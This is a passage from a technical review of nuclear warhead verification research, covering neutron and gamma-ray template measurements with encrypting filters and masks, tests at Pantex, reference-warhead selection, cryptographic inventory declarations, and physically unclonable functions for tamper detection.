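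They suggest that the host add *encryption plates*, extra layers of warhead material next to the item. If the plates have an unknown thickness P, the inspector can at best calculate D + P, an upper bound on D. The foil then no longer has to be secret. However, the plates make the measurement slower. In the example, three extra layers would reduce the first peak to an eighth, so the detectors would need eight times as long to collect the same number of photons. The 2018 experiment left the plates out to keep the signal strong.

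An upper bound on the pit's mass can be harmless if it is high enough. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that with a filter containing 1.8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, the inspector could infer only that the pit's mass is between zero and a value well above the critical mass. The host would have to make and guard a separate filter for each measurement angle.

Other parts of the data may also reveal information. The photon spectrum has a smooth background that contains a very large number of photons, and Vavrek and colleagues call a thorough analysis of the information it contains a vital next step. In the neutron version, an unexpected notch could reveal that the pit contains a particular element. The host could prevent this by putting every element with resonances in the measured range into the filter. A rotating shutter could also block all neutrons outside an agreed energy range, perhaps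 leaving only a single resonance.

### Physical encryption and zero knowledge

The 2018 and 2019 experimental papers both state that their methods fall short of zero knowledge. Engel and Danagoulian write that physical encryption protects most useful information but not necessarily all of it. An inspector could have predicted the result of a measurement with a correct preload, whereas the spectrum measured with a foil depends on both the warhead and the foil. The foil method's secrecy relies on the claim that too many combinations of warhead and foil fit the data, and a better analysis or outside knowledge of warhead design could narrow them down.

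Besides being sensitive to isotopes, the foil improves soundness. The same foil is used for the reference and the candidate, so a hoax cannot pass through a lucky pairing with a false preload. It can pass only if it produces the same spectrum as the reference, provided nobody alters the foil between the two measurements. A host could also make the filter so thick that too few neutrons reach the detector to show a difference, so the parties would have to agree on a minimum count rate.

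Unlike bubble detectors, resonance measurements need electronic equipment to record energies or arrival times. Because the signal is already encrypted when it reaches the equipment, a hidden memory would be less dangerous to the host than in an ordinary information barrier. Engel and Danagoulian still propose that the inspector supply n copies of the equipment and let the host take apart all but two. If two copies are rigged, the probability that neither is taken apart is 2/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies. Kowitt and colleagues use this formula as a limit on any undetected substitution, but that is too optimistic, because a single rigged copy among the ten has a 1 in 5 chance of not being taken apart.

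### Compact neutron sources

The 2019 experiment used a large accelerator and a 15-meter flight path, which would be hard to bring to a dismantlement site. In *Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis with a Compact Deuterium-Tritium Neutron Generator* (2020), Klein, Naqvi and colleagues replaced the accelerator with a portable fusion generator, surrounded by plastic to slow the neutrons, and shortened the path to 2.6 meters. In runs of ten minutes to two hours, they identified silver, cadmium, tungsten, indium and depleted uranium.

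Neutrons of similar energy are harder to separate over a short path, because they arrive almost together and the generator's pulse lasts 3.3 microseconds. Klein and colleagues could resolve lines only up to about 50 eV. They could not separate the uranium-238 line at 20.9 eV from a tungsten line at 21.1 eV, so an inspector who expects both metals would have to use the uranium line at 6.7 eV.

Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, measured nuclear materials over a two-meter path without a filter to hide them. From two hours of data, they estimated that a foil of highly enriched uranium contained 94.6 ± 4.8 percent uranium-235; the true value was 93.2 percent. For reactor-grade plutonium, they estimated 77 percent plutonium-239, against a true value of 80.7 percent. They underestimated the total amount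 of uranium by about 25 percent. An inspector with portable equipment could therefore learn the approximate isotopic composition of such materials if the host left out the filter.

Kowitt and colleagues combined a filter with their analog information barrier. The genuine item was a 0.7 mm foil of uranium enriched to 92 percent, the hoax was a plate of depleted uranium, and strips of uranium enriched to about 20 percent served as the filter. Their circuit counted neutrons in two time windows, one at the 8.8 eV resonance of uranium-235 and one where neither isotope has a resonance. The ratio of the first count to the second was 0.372 for the genuine foil and 0.482 for the hoax, a difference of 6 standard deviations.

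This setup protects information in two ways. The filter encrypts the signal, and the circuit restricts it by discarding everything outside the two windows. The restriction also removes the problem of the second line, since the inspector gets only one resonance. But it makes cheating easier in one respect, because a hoax has to match only one ratio instead of a whole spectrum. Kowitt and colleagues suggest measuring several narrow windows across the same resonance, whose shape changes with the thickness of the isotope. The measurement time would increase roughly in proportion to the number of windows.

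The 6-standard-deviation result comes from two days when the generator ran steadily. On a third day its output fluctuated, and that day's data give a difference of only about 3 standard deviations. Counting in both windows at the same time would largely eliminate this problem.

Gamma rays are another source of error, because some nuclear materials emit many of them and a detector can register them as neutrons. In *Characterization of GS20 and CLYC Detectors for Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis*, Subzwari, McDonald and Danagoulian (2026) compared the type of glass detector that Kowitt and colleagues used with a crystal that better distinguishes gamma rays from neutrons. They measured a tungsten sheet 1.5 mm thick and then added gamma-ray data from a thorium source. The uncertainty in the thickness rose from 0.15 to 0.19 mm with the glass but stayed at 0.13 mm with the crystal.

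### What the stand-ins leave untested

The first two encrypted experiments compared different elements rather than isotopes of the same element. One replaced uranium with lead, and the other replaced molybdenum with tungsten. The results probably apply to isotopes too, because physicists know the resonances of uranium and plutonium well, and the 2026 test with two kinds of uranium supports this. But the two kinds were close to opposite extremes of enrichment. Weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium differ less, and so far researchers have studied that difference behind a filter or mask only in simulations.

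In all three experiments, the "genuine candidate" was the reference object itself, measured again. This tests whether the equipment is stable, but not whether two separately manufactured warheads would match. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that pits may differ by up to 1 mm in size or ten years in age without causing false alarms, and that their method could detect a size reduction of 2 mm or less, depending on conditions. The margin between normal variation and a detectable hoax may therefore be small.

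The hoaxes were simple, as they were in the neutron simulations. Nobody has yet proved that a mixture of other elements cannot imitate the signature of uranium or plutonium, and Engel and Danagoulian leave this to future research.

The neutron method works best on a bare pit. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosives around a pit would weaken the beam about a thousandfold, so the host would have to take the warhead apart first. The inspector would then need assurance that the pit on the test stand came from that warhead. Photons of about 2 MeV can pass through an assembled warhead. This is the main practical reason to keep developing the foil method, even though it is slower and more expensive.

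## Tests on weapon-like assemblies and the problem of the reference warhead

Preloaded detectors and secret foils keep the warhead's design out of a computer, but they put secret information into the measuring equipment, so the host cannot let the inspector examine that equipment once it is ready. Marleau, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, argues in his *Final Summary Report* (2025) on the COGNIZANT detector that both methods only replace an electronic information barrier with a physical one. This makes the equipment harder to authenticate.

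Marleau and Krentz-Wee (2017) add in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol* that a measurement uses up the preload. The inspector therefore has no record to keep under seal, whereas in a conventional template system the two sides can record a measurement of the reference warhead, seal the record and compare other warheads with it for years.

The inspector's random choice of detectors answers part of this objection, because a host that has tampered with a few detectors can't control where they end up. Random choice doesn't help if the host has tampered with all of them in the same way. The inspector can test the detectors again afterward, but only if the result was a pass.

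### The 2014 tabletop exercise

In September 2014, specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia for a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of how the bubble-detector protocol would work in practice. One of them, Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos, had already helped the protocol's designers look for flaws. Marleau and colleagues published the findings in 2015.

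The panel concluded that the protocol combines two ideas, the preload and the inspector's last-minute choice of items and equipment, that inspectors could also use separately. It considered the choice one of the most important parts of the proposal. Hosts usually insist on controlling the whole measurement. A late choice gives the inspector a role in it without access to secret data, and works with any kind of detector.

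The panel was less convinced by the analogy with cryptography. When a prover claims to know the factors of a large number, both sides know the number. An inspector has nothing comparable to check a warhead against, so passing the test shows only that the items match each other. Even if every item a host had ever declared matched, they could all be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs a genuine warhead among the items, and the panel saw no alternative.

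### Equipment that the inspector can examine

Sandia's researchers then looked for a design without a preload. Marleau and Krentz-Wee considered two ideas that turned out to leak.

One was to let the inspector read the counts on the preloaded detectors after they had been shuffled, so that nobody could tell where each had been. In a simulated image of 1,600 pixels, about 230 had counts above 6,400, and these showed the object. An inspector could therefore estimate the object's size and how much radiation it emitted without knowing any pixel's position.

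The other idea was to point two cameras at two items and subtract one image from the other as the neutrons arrived. If the items match, the difference is zero on average, but its noise still depends on the original counts. The difference typically fluctuates by √1,800, or about 42, where 900 neutrons reach each camera, but by only about 14 where 100 do. An inspector who saw enough of these differences could reconstruct the image from the noise. A random preload avoids this leak because it evens out the noise as well as the average.

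Their third design, CONFIDANTE, uses a single detector and a rotating mask. It needs no beam because plutonium emits neutrons on its own. This avoids a problem that Princeton University (2016) listed as unsolved for its own method, how to use a beam safely on a real warhead. A comparison works as follows:

1. The detector stands in the middle of a hollow plastic cylinder about 1.1 meters across. The wall of the cylinder is a pattern of solid blocks and gaps, with a block directly opposite every gap.
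2. The host places two items on opposite sides of the cylinder, at the same distance and with the same side facing the detector.
3. The cylinder turns, and the detector counts neutrons at each angle.
4. If the items match, the count rate stays constant except for random noise.

For example, suppose that each item has three parts, which send 10, 30 and 20 neutrons per second toward the detector, and that the blocks stop all neutrons. Whenever a gap faces one part of item A, a block covers the same part of item B. In the last column, item B is a hoax whose middle part emits only 20:

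| Parts of item A that face gaps | From item A | From a matching item B | Total | Total with the hoax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Second | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

When the items match, every neutron the mask blocks on one side has a counterpart that gets through on the other. The total is always 60, so it doesn't reveal how the 60 divides among the parts. With the hoax, the total changes as the mask turns. Real blocks let some neutrons through, but these add the same amount to the total at every angle.

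The inspector may examine this equipment before, during and after the measurement, because the host has put nothing secret into it. The inspector can also place a small neutron source beside the items. The data should then produce an image of only that source, which shows that the detector is working and that a measurement is really taking place.

### What the count rate reveals

Krentz-Wee (2020) acknowledges in *Application of Fast-neutron Time-encoded Imaging for Warhead Verification* that the method is "not completely zero knowledge," because the inspector learns how many neutrons per second the items emit. Marleau and Krentz-Wee suggest that the host hide this number by adding a source of unknown strength directly above or below the detector, where the mask doesn't affect it. The two sides would have to limit the source's strength, because a very strong source would obscure the difference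 between a warhead and a hoax.

The mask also leaks a little information. A 10 cm block lets through about 8 percent of fast neutrons, so two matching points, one blocked and one not, normally contribute 1 + 0.08 = 1.08 units. When the edge of a block passes in front of the detector, some neutrons cross only part of the plastic. If the neutrons from each point cross 5 cm, the two points contribute only 0.57 units. The total therefore dips briefly, at times that depend on the shape of the items. The effect was too small to matter in the prototype's measurements, but Marleau warns that data saved from many measurements could reveal design information.

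Misplaced items leak information in a similar way, because their images no longer cancel exactly. If the items themselves differ, the data contain an image of the difference, as they do with a preload.

### A counter with two alarms

The Sandia group later worked out a procedure in which the inspector doesn't see the counts:

1. The inspectors open the system and examine the detector, electronics, motor and mask while the host watches.
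2. They test the detector with a neutron source that both sides have kept in joint custody. The inspectors choose its distance and the angle of the mask, and check that the count is what they expect.
3. The host places the two items. The inspectors set a counter to raise an alarm if the count is below an agreed minimum or above an agreed maximum.
4. The host turns the mask to a new angle, and the inspectors start a count of an agreed length. They see only whether an alarm has gone off. They then reset the counter, and both sides repeat this step for an agreed number of angles.

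*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2024) describes hardware that, apart from the motor control, needs only an analog unit that separates neutrons from gamma rays and a counter with two thresholds. This is much easier to inspect than a computer. But hiding the count from the inspectors brings back a very simple information barrier. The inspectors can also infer from the agreed thresholds roughly how many neutrons the items emit.

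The thresholds have to allow for the number of angles. If each lies two standard deviations from the expected count, a matching pair sets off a false alarm at about 4.6 percent of angles. Over 20 angles, it sets off at least one 61 percent of the time. Thresholds at three standard deviations reduce this to 5 percent, but smaller differences between items go unnoticed.

Alarms can also leak information if inspectors keep records. Suppose a dip lowers the count at one angle by half a standard deviation. With the narrower thresholds, 500 inspections would produce about 36 alarms at that angle instead of 23, enough to show that something about the item or the mask is different there. To prevent this, the host could vary the angles or limit what the inspectors record.

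### Tests with plutonium oxide

Marleau and Krentz-Wee tested the first prototype with californium sources and with two hemispherical shells of plutonium oxide at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. To measure how much the counts varied between angles, they used *Feynman Y*, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, minus 1. Pure Poisson noise gives a value of about 0.

| Objects | Hours | Feynman Y |
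|---|---|---|
| One californium source | 20 | 5.31 |
| The same data, with half of it shifted by half a turn | equivalent to 10 | 0.07 |
| Two californium sources on opposite sides | 22 | 0.23 |
| Two californium sources, 2.5° out of line | 22 | 0.56 |
| Two plutonium hemispheres in the same position | 68 | 0.02 |
| Two plutonium hemispheres, one turned by 90° | 48 | 0.23 |

The matching hemispheres canceled out well. However, the two matching californium sources gave the same Feynman Y value as the mismatched hemispheres, probably because a fault in the alignment procedure left them about 0.75° out of line. The californium sources also produced more counts, which makes a small misalignment more visible. A single Feynman Y threshold would therefore not suit every pair of objects.

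Marleau and Krentz-Wee estimated error rates by drawing counts at random from each hemisphere measurement to generate 10,000 artificial repeats of it. The results for the matching and mismatched pairs overlapped so much that no threshold could reliably tell them apart. By their figures, a threshold halfway between the two averages would misjudge about one in six pairs of each kind.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Drawing new counts from data that are already noisy adds a second layer of noise. Marleau and Krentz-Wee corrected for this by dividing the variance by two, but that also halves any variance caused by a real difference. Krentz-Wee later applied a standard chi-squared test to the hemispheres. Random noise alone would produce a result as uneven as the mismatched pair's about once in 10,000 measurements, and one as uneven as the matching pair's about once in eight. The test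 statistic took 15 to 25 hours to settle.

The mismatched hemispheres were the same two objects as the matching ones, with one turned on its side. An honest host that positioned a warhead wrongly could therefore fail in the same way as a cheating host. The data from this test also produced a rough image of the part that didn't match, a half-circle with a radius of about 5 cm.

Krentz-Wee used californium as a convenient stand-in for plutonium because neutrons from different fission sources have similar energies. A host could use it in a hoax for the same reason, which points to a weakness in soundness.

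COGNIZANT, the gamma-ray version, is meant to reduce this problem, because gamma-ray energies differ from one isotope to another. Warheads also emit many more gamma rays than neutrons, and a thinner mask of tungsten or lead can stop them. Marleau aimed for a mask under 50 kg and a measurement of an hour or less. But a gamma-ray image shows mainly the outside of a piece of plutonium, because the metal absorbs gamma rays from deeper inside. When the researchers joined the two oxide hemispheres into a hollow ball, the neutron image showed the cavity, while the gamma-ray image looked like a solid ball.

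### Twenty trials in the laboratory

Sweany, Marleau and colleagues tested the procedure with two alarms and published the results in December 2025 under the same title as the conference paper. According to Marleau, machines moved two matched radioactive sources in circles, so that over time each looked like a ring. In the matching tests, both rings had the same radius of 5, 10 or 15 cm. In the others, one ring's radius was 2 cm larger.

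Over twenty trials, the alarm rates for mismatched rings agreed with the model's predictions within the uncertainties. Sweany and colleagues conclude that these rates are high enough to encourage states to comply with a treaty, but twenty trials can confirm them only roughly. A system that caught a hoax in all twenty trials could still miss up to 14 percent of such hoaxes, at 95 percent confidence. The rings were also bare sources, without the metal and other materials that surround plutonium in a warhead.

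### The measurements at Pantex

In the week of August 25, 2025, the Sandia team began measuring more realistic objects at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. The plant offered five "nuclear explosive-like assemblies." Each consisted only of the physics package, the nuclear part of a weapon, without the high explosives and electrical components. The team chose two and measured each with both CONFIDANTE and COGNIZANT.

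Marleau reports that the measurements demonstrated both a match and a mismatch with each of three kinds of radiation: fast neutrons; gamma rays of 300 to 475 keV (thousand electronvolts), which indicate plutonium; and gamma rays of 700 to 3,000 keV, which indicate uranium. His public summary gives no measuring times, count rates or error rates. It also doesn't describe how the two assemblies differed, so a reader can't tell how hard the mismatch was to detect. A separate report contains the detailed results.

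The match probably came from two measurements of one assembly. The team had hoped for two identical assemblies, but if none were available, it planned to measure one assembly twice, shift one of the measurements by half a turn and add them together. Marleau doesn't state which he did, but the team measured only two assemblies and also reported a mismatch, which suggests that the two were different.

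Such a combined match tests the detector and the mask on a realistic object, but it leaves out the slight differences between two real warheads and the host's need to line them up. In the californium tests, the artificial match gave a Feynman Y of 0.07 and the real pair 0.23, although the real pair also had about twice as much measuring time in which a misalignment could show. The Pantex campaign is still the most realistic test so far, since the other zero-knowledge experiments used cubes, foils, plates or small sources, but it did not include explosives, which would scatter and slow some of the neutrons on their way to the detector.

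### Where the reference warhead comes from

The genuine warhead the inspector needs is sometimes called the "golden" warhead. Krentz-Wee points out that it doesn't have to be part of every comparison. If A matches B and B matches C, a later comparison between C and a genuine warhead also confirms A and B. The two sides could begin comparing items before they agree on a reference, if they seal each item afterward.

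Differences can add up over a long chain of comparisons, because a match always allows for some difference. If each comparison tolerates 1 mm, the last item in a chain of ten comparisons could differ from the reference by 1 cm. Comparing every item directly with the reference, or with an item that has itself been matched directly to the reference, would keep the difference small.

No measurement of this kind can show that the reference itself is genuine. Marleau and colleagues note that even if the reference comes from a deployed missile, a treaty partner might suspect that the host had installed a fake there for this purpose. They suggest choosing several warheads at random from a large missile force and testing whether they match one another.

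Suppose a state has 400 missiles with one warhead each, all of the same type, and has put fakes on 40 of them. An inspector who picks one missile at random has a 10 percent chance of getting a fake, but one who picks three has only about a 1 in 1,070 chance of getting three fakes, and any mixture of real and fake warheads should fail the comparison. For an even chance of supplying three fakes, the state would have to put fakes on 318 of its missiles and give up most of that force. This is strong evidence that the chosen warheads are real, but it rests on the state's interest in its own defense, not on physics. The method also works only for types that are on missiles, not for types kept entirely in storage, and stored weapons are among those a new treaty would be meant to add.

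After the choice, the inspector has to be sure that the warhead on the test stand is the one taken from the missile. The two countries would put it in a container under both their seals, watch its transport and keep it in joint custody between inspections. If the host could open the seals unnoticed, it could replace the reference with a fake, and every later fake of the same kind would pass.

A preload leaves no sealed record to guard in place of the reference warhead. Marleau and colleagues point out that the bubble-detector protocol therefore needs the warhead itself at every inspection, perhaps for decades. The warhead would age during that time, and the host might need access to it for maintenance. The panel asked whether some protocol could instead prove that an item matches the reference as it was when the treaty began, but left the question open.

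Governments have practiced parts of warhead verification. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed ways to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons with attribute checks behind information barriers, but the two countries never put the system into operation. In a 2009 exercise by the United Kingdom and Norway, inspectors followed a mock weapon through its dismantlement, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and Sweden held a larger exercise, Letterpress, at a British air base in 2017. Such exercises can test seals, escorts and access rules under realistic conditions, but they are a weaker test of whether inspectors could identify a fake reference, because the participants had agreed beforehand what the mock weapon stood for.

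### Cryptographic declarations of warhead inventories

Inspectors also need to know how many warheads exist and where they are, but a complete list would tell an enemy what to attack. In 2005 a US National Academies report suggested that states exchange declarations in coded form and reveal them gradually. Perry and Zhukov (2025) develop this idea in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*.

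Their system gives each warhead a "passport," a chain of records. Whenever the owner moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, the following happens:

1. The owner writes a new record with the date, location, status, operation, people involved and several other details. The record also contains a code that links it to the previous one.
2. A computer combines each detail with a secret random number and runs the result through a *hash function*, which produces a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It then combines all the codes into one. This final code is the commitment, and the owner sends it to the other country.
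3. The owner also sends a short digital zero-knowledge proof that the new record follows the treaty's rules, given the previous one. For example, the trip took a permitted amount of time and ended at a permitted site.
4. At agreed intervals, the other country picks some commitments and asks the owner to reveal certain details. It can check them against the code without seeing the rest of the record.

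In one example, Russia asks about a commitment and learns that the United States was maintaining a warhead at Pantex. Because the records are linked, Russia can also work out what the previous record contained, but unopened commitments don't even show which warhead they belong to. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the permitted time, the owner can't produce the usual proof, so it marks the record as an exception and explains what happened.

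The United States and Russia don't trust each other's hash functions, so the system uses one from each country and puts the two codes side by side. To change a record later without detection, a cheat would have to break both functions. Using both protects only against forgery, although Perry and Zhukov describe it as protection against weaknesses in either one. If either function had a hidden flaw that revealed its input, the owner's secrets would leak however good the other was. The proofs also depend on shared numbers from a setup phase. Anyone who kept the secret values behind those numbers could forge proofs, so the two countries would have to generate the numbers together.

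More fundamentally, the proofs show only that the records of a warhead's declared history are consistent, not that the warhead exists or that the owner has declared every warhead. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that both countries already use to manage their arsenals. They argue that a second, false database would be dangerous to maintain, since the owner could lose track of real weapons and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. These risks make large-scale deception harder, but they do not rule out a few undeclared warheads.

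The system's developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system could complement inspections, which Perry and Zhukov also consider important for a future agreement. An inspector could pick a commitment at random, ask for the location, go there and compare the item with a reference. The owner would have committed to the record before knowing which warhead the inspector would choose.

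### Verification after New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without legally binding limits, inspections or verification arrangements for their arsenals, according to RFE/RL. Russia had already refused inspections in 2022, suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped carrying out its verification provisions, although it promised to respect the main limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. After the treaty expired, President Trump rejected President Putin's offer to keep the limits voluntarily, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Each country can still monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence, but these cannot show what is inside a container.

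No treaty has used a zero-knowledge inspection. The United States and Russia signed their last arms treaty in 2010, two years before Glaser and colleagues proposed their protocol. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*, Marleau argues for developing the equipment anyway, because there will be little time for research once negotiations begin.

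## Laboratory tests on chips and rooms

After a warhead passes inspection, it goes back into a store that the host controls. The inspectors go home and may have to leave equipment behind. Researchers have tested several ways to check, from a distance or on a later visit, that nobody has moved, opened or replaced the warhead or the equipment. Most of these methods use physical irregularities that are very hard to copy.

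### Physically unclonable functions

Two chips from the same production line are never quite identical, because the speed of their transistors, for example, varies slightly and at random. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is an object that turns such variation into responses that someone can measure. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) compares these responses to a fingerprint in silicon. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a PUF should have four properties:

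- Measuring its response to a challenge, such as a set of input signals, is easy.
- The responses carry information about which object produced them.
- Nobody can build a second object, or write a program, that gives nearly the same responses.
- Altering the object changes at least some of its responses.

A *strong PUF* accepts so many challenges that nobody can record all the responses. Before giving the object to the prover, the verifier measures its responses to some random challenges and keeps the list secret. To check the object later, she sends a challenge from the list, compares the answer with her record and crosses the challenge off. Responses change with temperature and age, so she has to accept answers that are close to her record, which makes imitation easier.

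The verifier learns almost nothing new from an honest answer, because it is already on her list, and a simulator could copy it from there. If the method leaks secrets, it does so mainly when she makes the list or when an answer differs from it.

### Virtual proofs of reality

In *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, Rührmair (2014) asked how someone could prove a physical statement over an ordinary data connection, such as that an object has a certain temperature, that two objects are a certain distance apart, or that someone has irreversibly altered or destroyed an object. The usual solution is a sensor that signs its readings with a secret key, but a prover who extracts the key can sign false readings. In Rührmair's approach, the verifier prepares a *witness object* and gives it to the prover, and the proof doesn't rely on secret keys or trustworthy sensors on the prover's side. Even a prover who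 opens, studies and changes the object should be unable to prove a false claim.

The witness object for temperature is a chip whose responses depend on how warm it is. If the verifier has recorded its responses at 20 °C and at 60 °C, she can tell from later responses which of the two temperatures the chip is at. The witness objects for distance contain disordered material that scatters laser light into an irregular pattern. When the light passes through both objects, the pattern depends on their relative position.

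Destruction is harder to prove, because a prover who still has the intact object can fake it by giving wrong answers on purpose. The damage must therefore make possible a response that the intact object could not have produced.

*Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reports proof-of-concept experiments for all its circuit and optical protocols, and also proposes protocols based on quantum systems. Proof-of-concept experiments can show that real objects respond as the protocol needs, but calculating a soundness error would also require a limit on how well a determined cheat could imitate the object.

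These proofs protect the prover's secrets fairly well, because the verifier's list describes only an object that she supplied. But she could hide a recording device in it. The prover may look for one, but opening the object could change its responses and make an honest prover fail. This is the conflict between authentication and certification again. The proof also covers only the witness object, so a prover who claims that a warehouse is cold could keep the chip in a refrigerator.

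### A room that works as a fingerprint

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) turned a whole room into a PUF. They wanted a way to monitor warheads in storage, which make up about 70 percent of the world's stockpile. The team included Philippe, Barak and Glaser, who had worked on the neutron protocol.

The test room was a steel container 6 meters long with empty steel drums inside. It also held two antennas and twenty small aluminum mirrors, which motors could turn to 200 positions each. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off the mirrors, walls and drums before they reach the other. The response is the strength of the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz. An inspection would go as follows:

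1. The inspector installs the equipment, and the two sides seal the room.
2. The inspector sets the mirrors to many random combinations of positions, records each response and keeps the list secret.
3. After returning home, the inspector sends the host a combination from the list. The host sets the mirrors and must return the response within a short agreed time.
4. The inspector compares the response with the record and deletes that entry. In between, she sends random combinations that are not on the list, so the host cannot tell which answers she is able to check. The queries come perhaps a minute apart, which leaves the host little time to tamper with the room between them.

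Over four weeks, responses to the same combination differed much less than responses to different combinations did. Moving one drum by about 1 mm changed the response by more than the average drift plus three standard deviations. Moving it by 7.5 mm had as large an effect as removing it, so the inspector could not tell from the size of the change whether someone had stolen a drum or merely bumped it.

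If the drift followed a normal distribution, a threshold this strict would also reject about one honest answer in 740. With one checkable answer a minute, that is about two false alarms a day, so the inspector would have to combine several answers before raising an alarm.

### Attempts to imitate the room

A host that wanted to empty the room could first try to record every response. Neighboring mirror positions give similar responses, so Tobisch and colleagues count only about eight distinct positions per mirror. Twenty mirrors still allow 8^20 combinations, or about 10^18. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take about 15 billion years.

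The host could also build a replica. Tobisch and colleagues did not test this, but suggested that the inspector make a replica harder to build by bringing irregular objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminum foil. A full computer simulation of the container would have to solve within seconds for about a trillion unknowns, about a thousand times more than in the largest simulations they knew of.

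The most promising attack was machine learning. Tobisch and colleagues trained several kinds of models on up to 1.28 million responses. The best was a neural network, but with 16 or 20 mirrors its predictions were still too inaccurate to fool the inspector. They estimated from the trend how much data it would need:

| Mirrors | Responses needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 3 million | about 2 weeks |
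| 20 | about 11 million | about 8 weeks |

Eight weeks is short for a treaty that may last for decades, and the host can collect responses whenever it isn't answering a query. If the data requirement keeps growing at the rate these two estimates imply, a system with 40 mirrors would resist the same network for eight or nine years. Tobisch and colleagues expect better networks to reduce the data requirement only by a constant factor, but even a factor of ten would cut eight weeks to less than one.

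The inspector must also keep the list secret from the host, even though it is made inside the host's building. If a hidden camera recorded the mirror positions in step 2, the host could later measure the same combinations, store the responses and empty the room.

### What the responses reveal

Tobisch and colleagues do not estimate how much the inspector learns about the room. Radio waves at these frequencies do not pass through a closed steel drum, so its contents stay hidden. But the responses depend on the shape and position of everything outside the drums. The list therefore gives the inspector many radio measurements of the host's store, and the extra queries in step 4 add more. At one query a minute, the inspector would receive about 52 million numbers a year.

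Reconstructing the room's layout from these numbers would be difficult for much the same reason that simulating the room is difficult. But the inspector has years to analyze the data, while a host trying to fake an answer by simulation would have only seconds. The method as a whole is not zero-knowledge, because a simulator that knew only that nothing had changed could not produce the list. A host could reduce the leak by putting everything sensitive in metal containers, which it would probably do anyway before letting an inspector into the room.

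The containers also limit what the inspector can conclude. Someone could empty a drum undetected, without moving it, if he entered and left between two queries and put everything back to within a millimeter. The check also cannot show that the drums held warheads when the two sides sealed the room.

### Enclosures that detect a needle

In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues used the same physics to protect a computer. They put two antennas inside a metal case and compared the signal between them with a reference measurement. A robot pushed needles through holes in the lid, as an attacker might to tap a circuit. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. In a running server, with its fans and changing temperatures, it reliably detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm over ten days.

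The original system used a 7 GHz range of frequencies, which could interfere with other radio users. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tried to make do with less by adding a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings. They pushed a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into a desktop computer at 250 positions. With the full 7 GHz, they missed none. With only 20 MHz, the results depended heavily on the computer's fan:

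| Panel settings | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | off | set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | on | set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | on | set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | on | set with fan off | 2% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | on | set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

The false-alarm rates of zero are less impressive than they look, because Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set each threshold at the largest deviation they had measured without a needle. This ruled out false alarms under the same conditions. A real system would have to run for months without a false alarm, because the usual response to an alarm is to erase the computer's secrets.

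The panel also helps against an attacker who knows how the needle changes the signal and transmits a second signal to cancel the change. If the panel's settings are random and secret, the attacker can cancel only the average effect. In a simulated attack based on measurements, the system missed fewer than 10 percent of needles when it used 320 MHz. But this defense needs many random settings, and the system needs carefully tuned settings to ignore the fan. Combining the two is a task for future work.

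A radio enclosure leaks little information, because the measurements stay inside and only an alarm comes out. It suits an owner who wants to protect a server from intruders. An inspector who left one in the host's building would have to trust a monitor that the host has access to. The monitor also needs constant power, and Staat and colleagues treat any interruption as possible tampering. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest using the panel for virtual proofs, with its settings as the challenge, but have not yet shown that the responses are hard enough to predict.

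A protective foil can work without constant power. The foil wraps around a circuit board and contains a mesh of electrodes with slightly irregular electrical properties. When the device starts, it measures the mesh and calculates its secret key from the result, so the key doesn't exist while the power is off. Drilling through the foil destroys part of the mesh and therefore the key.

The device must tolerate small changes from heat and aging, but not the damage from a drill. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated how many measuring points this takes. In one practical scenario, a key as strong as a standard 128-bit one needs at least 459 points. They derived this limit mathematically rather than by testing a foil.

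### Telling chips of the same model apart

An inspector may also want to know whether a chip is the one she registered earlier. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 processors, a type used for AI, rented through a cloud service. Their program makes the many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. A number called the seed changes the course of the race, so the owner cannot just send back an old result.

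Tee and Happel ran the program ten times per chip with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the register and matched the other two against it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match of two runs identified the right chip every time (95 percent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 percent).

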